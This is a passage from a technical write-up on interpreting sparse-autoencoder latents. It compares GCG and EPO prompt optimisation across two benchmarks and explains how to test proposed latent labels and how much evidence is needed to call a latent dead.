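| Layers | 15 and above | 3, 7, 11, 17, 21 and 25 |
| Fluency filter | Cross-entropy from 3 to 9 | None |

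The fluency filter alone does not explain the conflict. It clearly hurt GCG, but EPO also led in the averages that Graham and colleagues report without the filter. Those averages are unreliable, but they include the fluent, weaker prompts that EPO keeps on purpose, so they may understate EPO's lead when only the strongest prompts are compared.

The choice of layers doesn't explain it either. GCG got worse in later layers, but Cardoso and colleagues report that EPO did poorly throughout, including in layers within ContextBench's range. If prompt length had any effect in their benchmark, it should have helped EPO, because only EPO's prompts could grow beyond ten tokens.

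Which token positions count may matter more. Suppose a latent fires on 1% of tokens and the starting prompts behave like ordinary text. There is then a 66% chance that at least one of ContextBench's three 36-token starts activates the latent somewhere. With six starts and only the last token counting, as for GCG in the ADAPT benchmark, the chance is 6%. A search that begins with an inactive latent may have no gradient, so additional starts help more in that benchmark, where EPO had only one start.

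Cardoso and colleagues themselves attribute much of EPO's poor result to this difference in independent attempts. A rough calculation suggests that it could also account for the opposite result in ContextBench. Suppose one EPO search is as good as the best of *q* independent GCG searches. Six GCG searches should then beat it with probability 6/(6 + *q*). Setting this equal to 63.2% gives

$$q = \frac{6}{0.632} - 6 \approx 3.5$$

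EPO's populations in ContextBench had eight prompts instead of six, so each search there may have been worth up to 4.7 GCG searches. Three EPO searches would then equal 10.5 to 14 GCG searches. GCG had only three, and after the filter an average of 1.55 prompts remained for each latent where it had any. When the target was the average activation over the text, GCG returned about 23 prompts per latent. If those came from independent searches, the calculation gives these win rates for EPO:

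| ContextBench comparison | GCG attempts | Predicted EPO win rate | Reported EPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation, no filter | 3 | 78–82% | Not reported |
| Highest activation, with filter | 1.55 | 87–90% | 92.4% |
| Average activation, with filter | 23 | 31–37% | 29.6% |

The predictions come close to both reported results, even though one favours EPO and the other GCG. This could be partly luck. The calculation assumes that an EPO search is worth about the same in two benchmarks with different prompt lengths and step counts, and it leaves out the prompts that the filter removed in the comparison of average activations. It also treats GCG's 23 prompts as independent, which Graham and colleagues don't confirm. But the calculation shows that the two benchmarks can disagree without either method being better in general.

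A direct test would run GCG and EPO on the same latents with the same total number of prompts, and vary only how many independent searches share that total. Until someone runs this test, the ADAPT benchmark is the better guide for a user who only wants a high activation, because both methods tested the same number of prompts there. Its results favour several separate GCG searches over one EPO search. EPO is still the better choice for fluent prompts.

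### Testing a proposed meaning

A prompt that strongly activates a latent suggests a hypothesis about what the latent represents, which can be tested on texts not used in the search. The most obvious test is to write ordinary texts that fit the proposed meaning and check whether they activate the latent.

Some latents will probably fail to fire on inputs that fit their apparent description. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a latent that seems to fire on words starting with "s" but does not fire on "short", where a more specific latent for that word fires instead. Neither an optimised prompt full of other words starting with "s" nor a list of top dataset examples would reveal this gap.

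Texts that should not activate the latent are as important to test as texts that should. Ronge and colleagues tested a latent labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" and found that it also fires on "Coffin". Another latent, labelled as responding to drinks, fires after "cup of" and "drank" even when the next word is "poison", but does not fire on "coffee" alone. A researcher who tested only sentences about drinking coffee would have accepted both labels.

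The best negative examples differ from the positive ones in a single respect. For a supposed coffee latent, they could include similarly spelled words and the same sentence with "coffee" replaced by another drink or an unrelated noun. Random web text is also necessary, because nobody can think in advance of everything else that might activate the latent. In one extreme case, a latent labelled as responding to climate change was active on 96.67% of all tokens, so it would activate reliably on texts about climate change but also on nearly any other text.

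Bondielli and colleagues show that a test of positive examples can be misleading. They selected the groups of latents that best predicted parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, and tested them on simple sentences like "I see the dog". At least one latent from the right group fired for 94% of the correct labels, but only 19% of the labels the groups assigned were correct, because the groups also fired on many other words. These figures are for groups of latents, which fire more often than single latents, and the first-word latents caused some of the errors.

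Even a low false-positive rate can be too high for a rare concept. Suppose a latent fires on 95% of the tokens that express a concept and 2% of those that don't, and the concept accounts for 0.1% of all tokens. Among 100,000 tokens, the latent fires on 95 of the 100 relevant ones and on 1,998 others, so only 4.5% of its activations involve the concept. Latents are usually more specific at high activations, so a researcher can raise the activation threshold and count again. The latent's label should state the threshold at which the label is accurate.

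The optimised prompt also needs an edited version that keeps the supposed cause of the activation and replaces everything else with ordinary words. If most of the activation remains, the prompt and the ordinary texts support the same explanation. If the activation drops sharply, the prompt may have activated the latent through an unusual computation, which comparing activations in earlier layers could reveal.

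All these tests measure what activates the latent, not how it affects the model's output. Ronge and colleagues artificially activated a latent labelled "mentions of tennis" while the model completed "My favorite sport is". At a low setting, the model changed its answer from baseball to soccer, and it named tennis only when they doubled the setting. A label based on activating texts would not have predicted these results.

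### Claiming that nothing activates a latent

A failed search is informative only if the search would probably have succeeded on a live latent. Suppose each independent run activates a live latent with probability *p*. All *n* runs then fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To bring this below 5%, one needs

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

At 80 seconds per run, the cost is as follows:

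| Success rate per run | Failures needed | GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 minutes |
| 20% | 14 | 19 minutes |
| 10% | 29 | 39 minutes |
| 5.1% | 58 | 77 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 6.6 hours |

The rate of 5.1% is EPO's success rate for the one-token password in ContextBench. For the two-token password, none of EPO's 50 prompts succeeded. One can turn the formula around to find the highest success rate that is still compatible with such a result at the same confidence level:

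$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 50 failures this is 5.8%, so they don't rule out the success rate for one token. All 50 runs also began with the same sentence, so their failures may not be independent. If that sentence is a bad starting point for the password, running the search from it another 50 times would add little evidence.

If dead latents are rare, a negative result can reach 95% confidence even though the latent is probably live, so it needs more evidence than the table suggests. Suppose an SAE has 10,000 latents, of which 100 are dead, and a search activates any live latent in 20% of runs. After 14 runs on each latent, the search will have failed every time on all 100 dead latents and on about 435 live ones, so a latent it never activated still has an 81% probability of being live. Each latent would need 34 runs before 95% of those never activated were dead.

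The success rate must come from comparable targets, because an average can hide large differences. Suppose the search succeeds in 39% of runs on half of the live latents and in 1% on the other half. The average is 20%, and 14 runs would be enough if every latent had that rate. With this mix, all 14 runs would fail on 43% of the live latents, nearly all of them in the difficult half. If the new latent resembles that half, 299 runs are needed.

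Comparable latents should come from the same SAE and layer, have a similar density, and require similarly long patterns. The same criterion for success should apply to all of them, since switching a latent on is easier than reaching half of its maximum. For a suspected dead latent, the best comparison is with live latents that fire extremely rarely. Finding enough of them takes a large corpus scan, which may also turn up text that activates the suspected latent.

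The measured success rate is uncertain. If a search succeeds in 4 of 20 runs on comparable latents, the estimate is 20%, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 44%. At the lower end, a researcher needs about 50 failures, instead of the 14 needed at 20%. A cautious researcher would plan for the lower end or test more known latents first.

Running a search more times doesn't help if it can't produce the kind of prompt that activates the latent. For example, no number of ten-token searches will activate a latent that fires only after several paragraphs in the same style. This problem won't show up in the success rate on comparable latents if those latents all respond to short phrases. The claim should therefore specify the kind of prompt the search covered, as in "none of 58 searches found a ten-token prompt that activates this latent".
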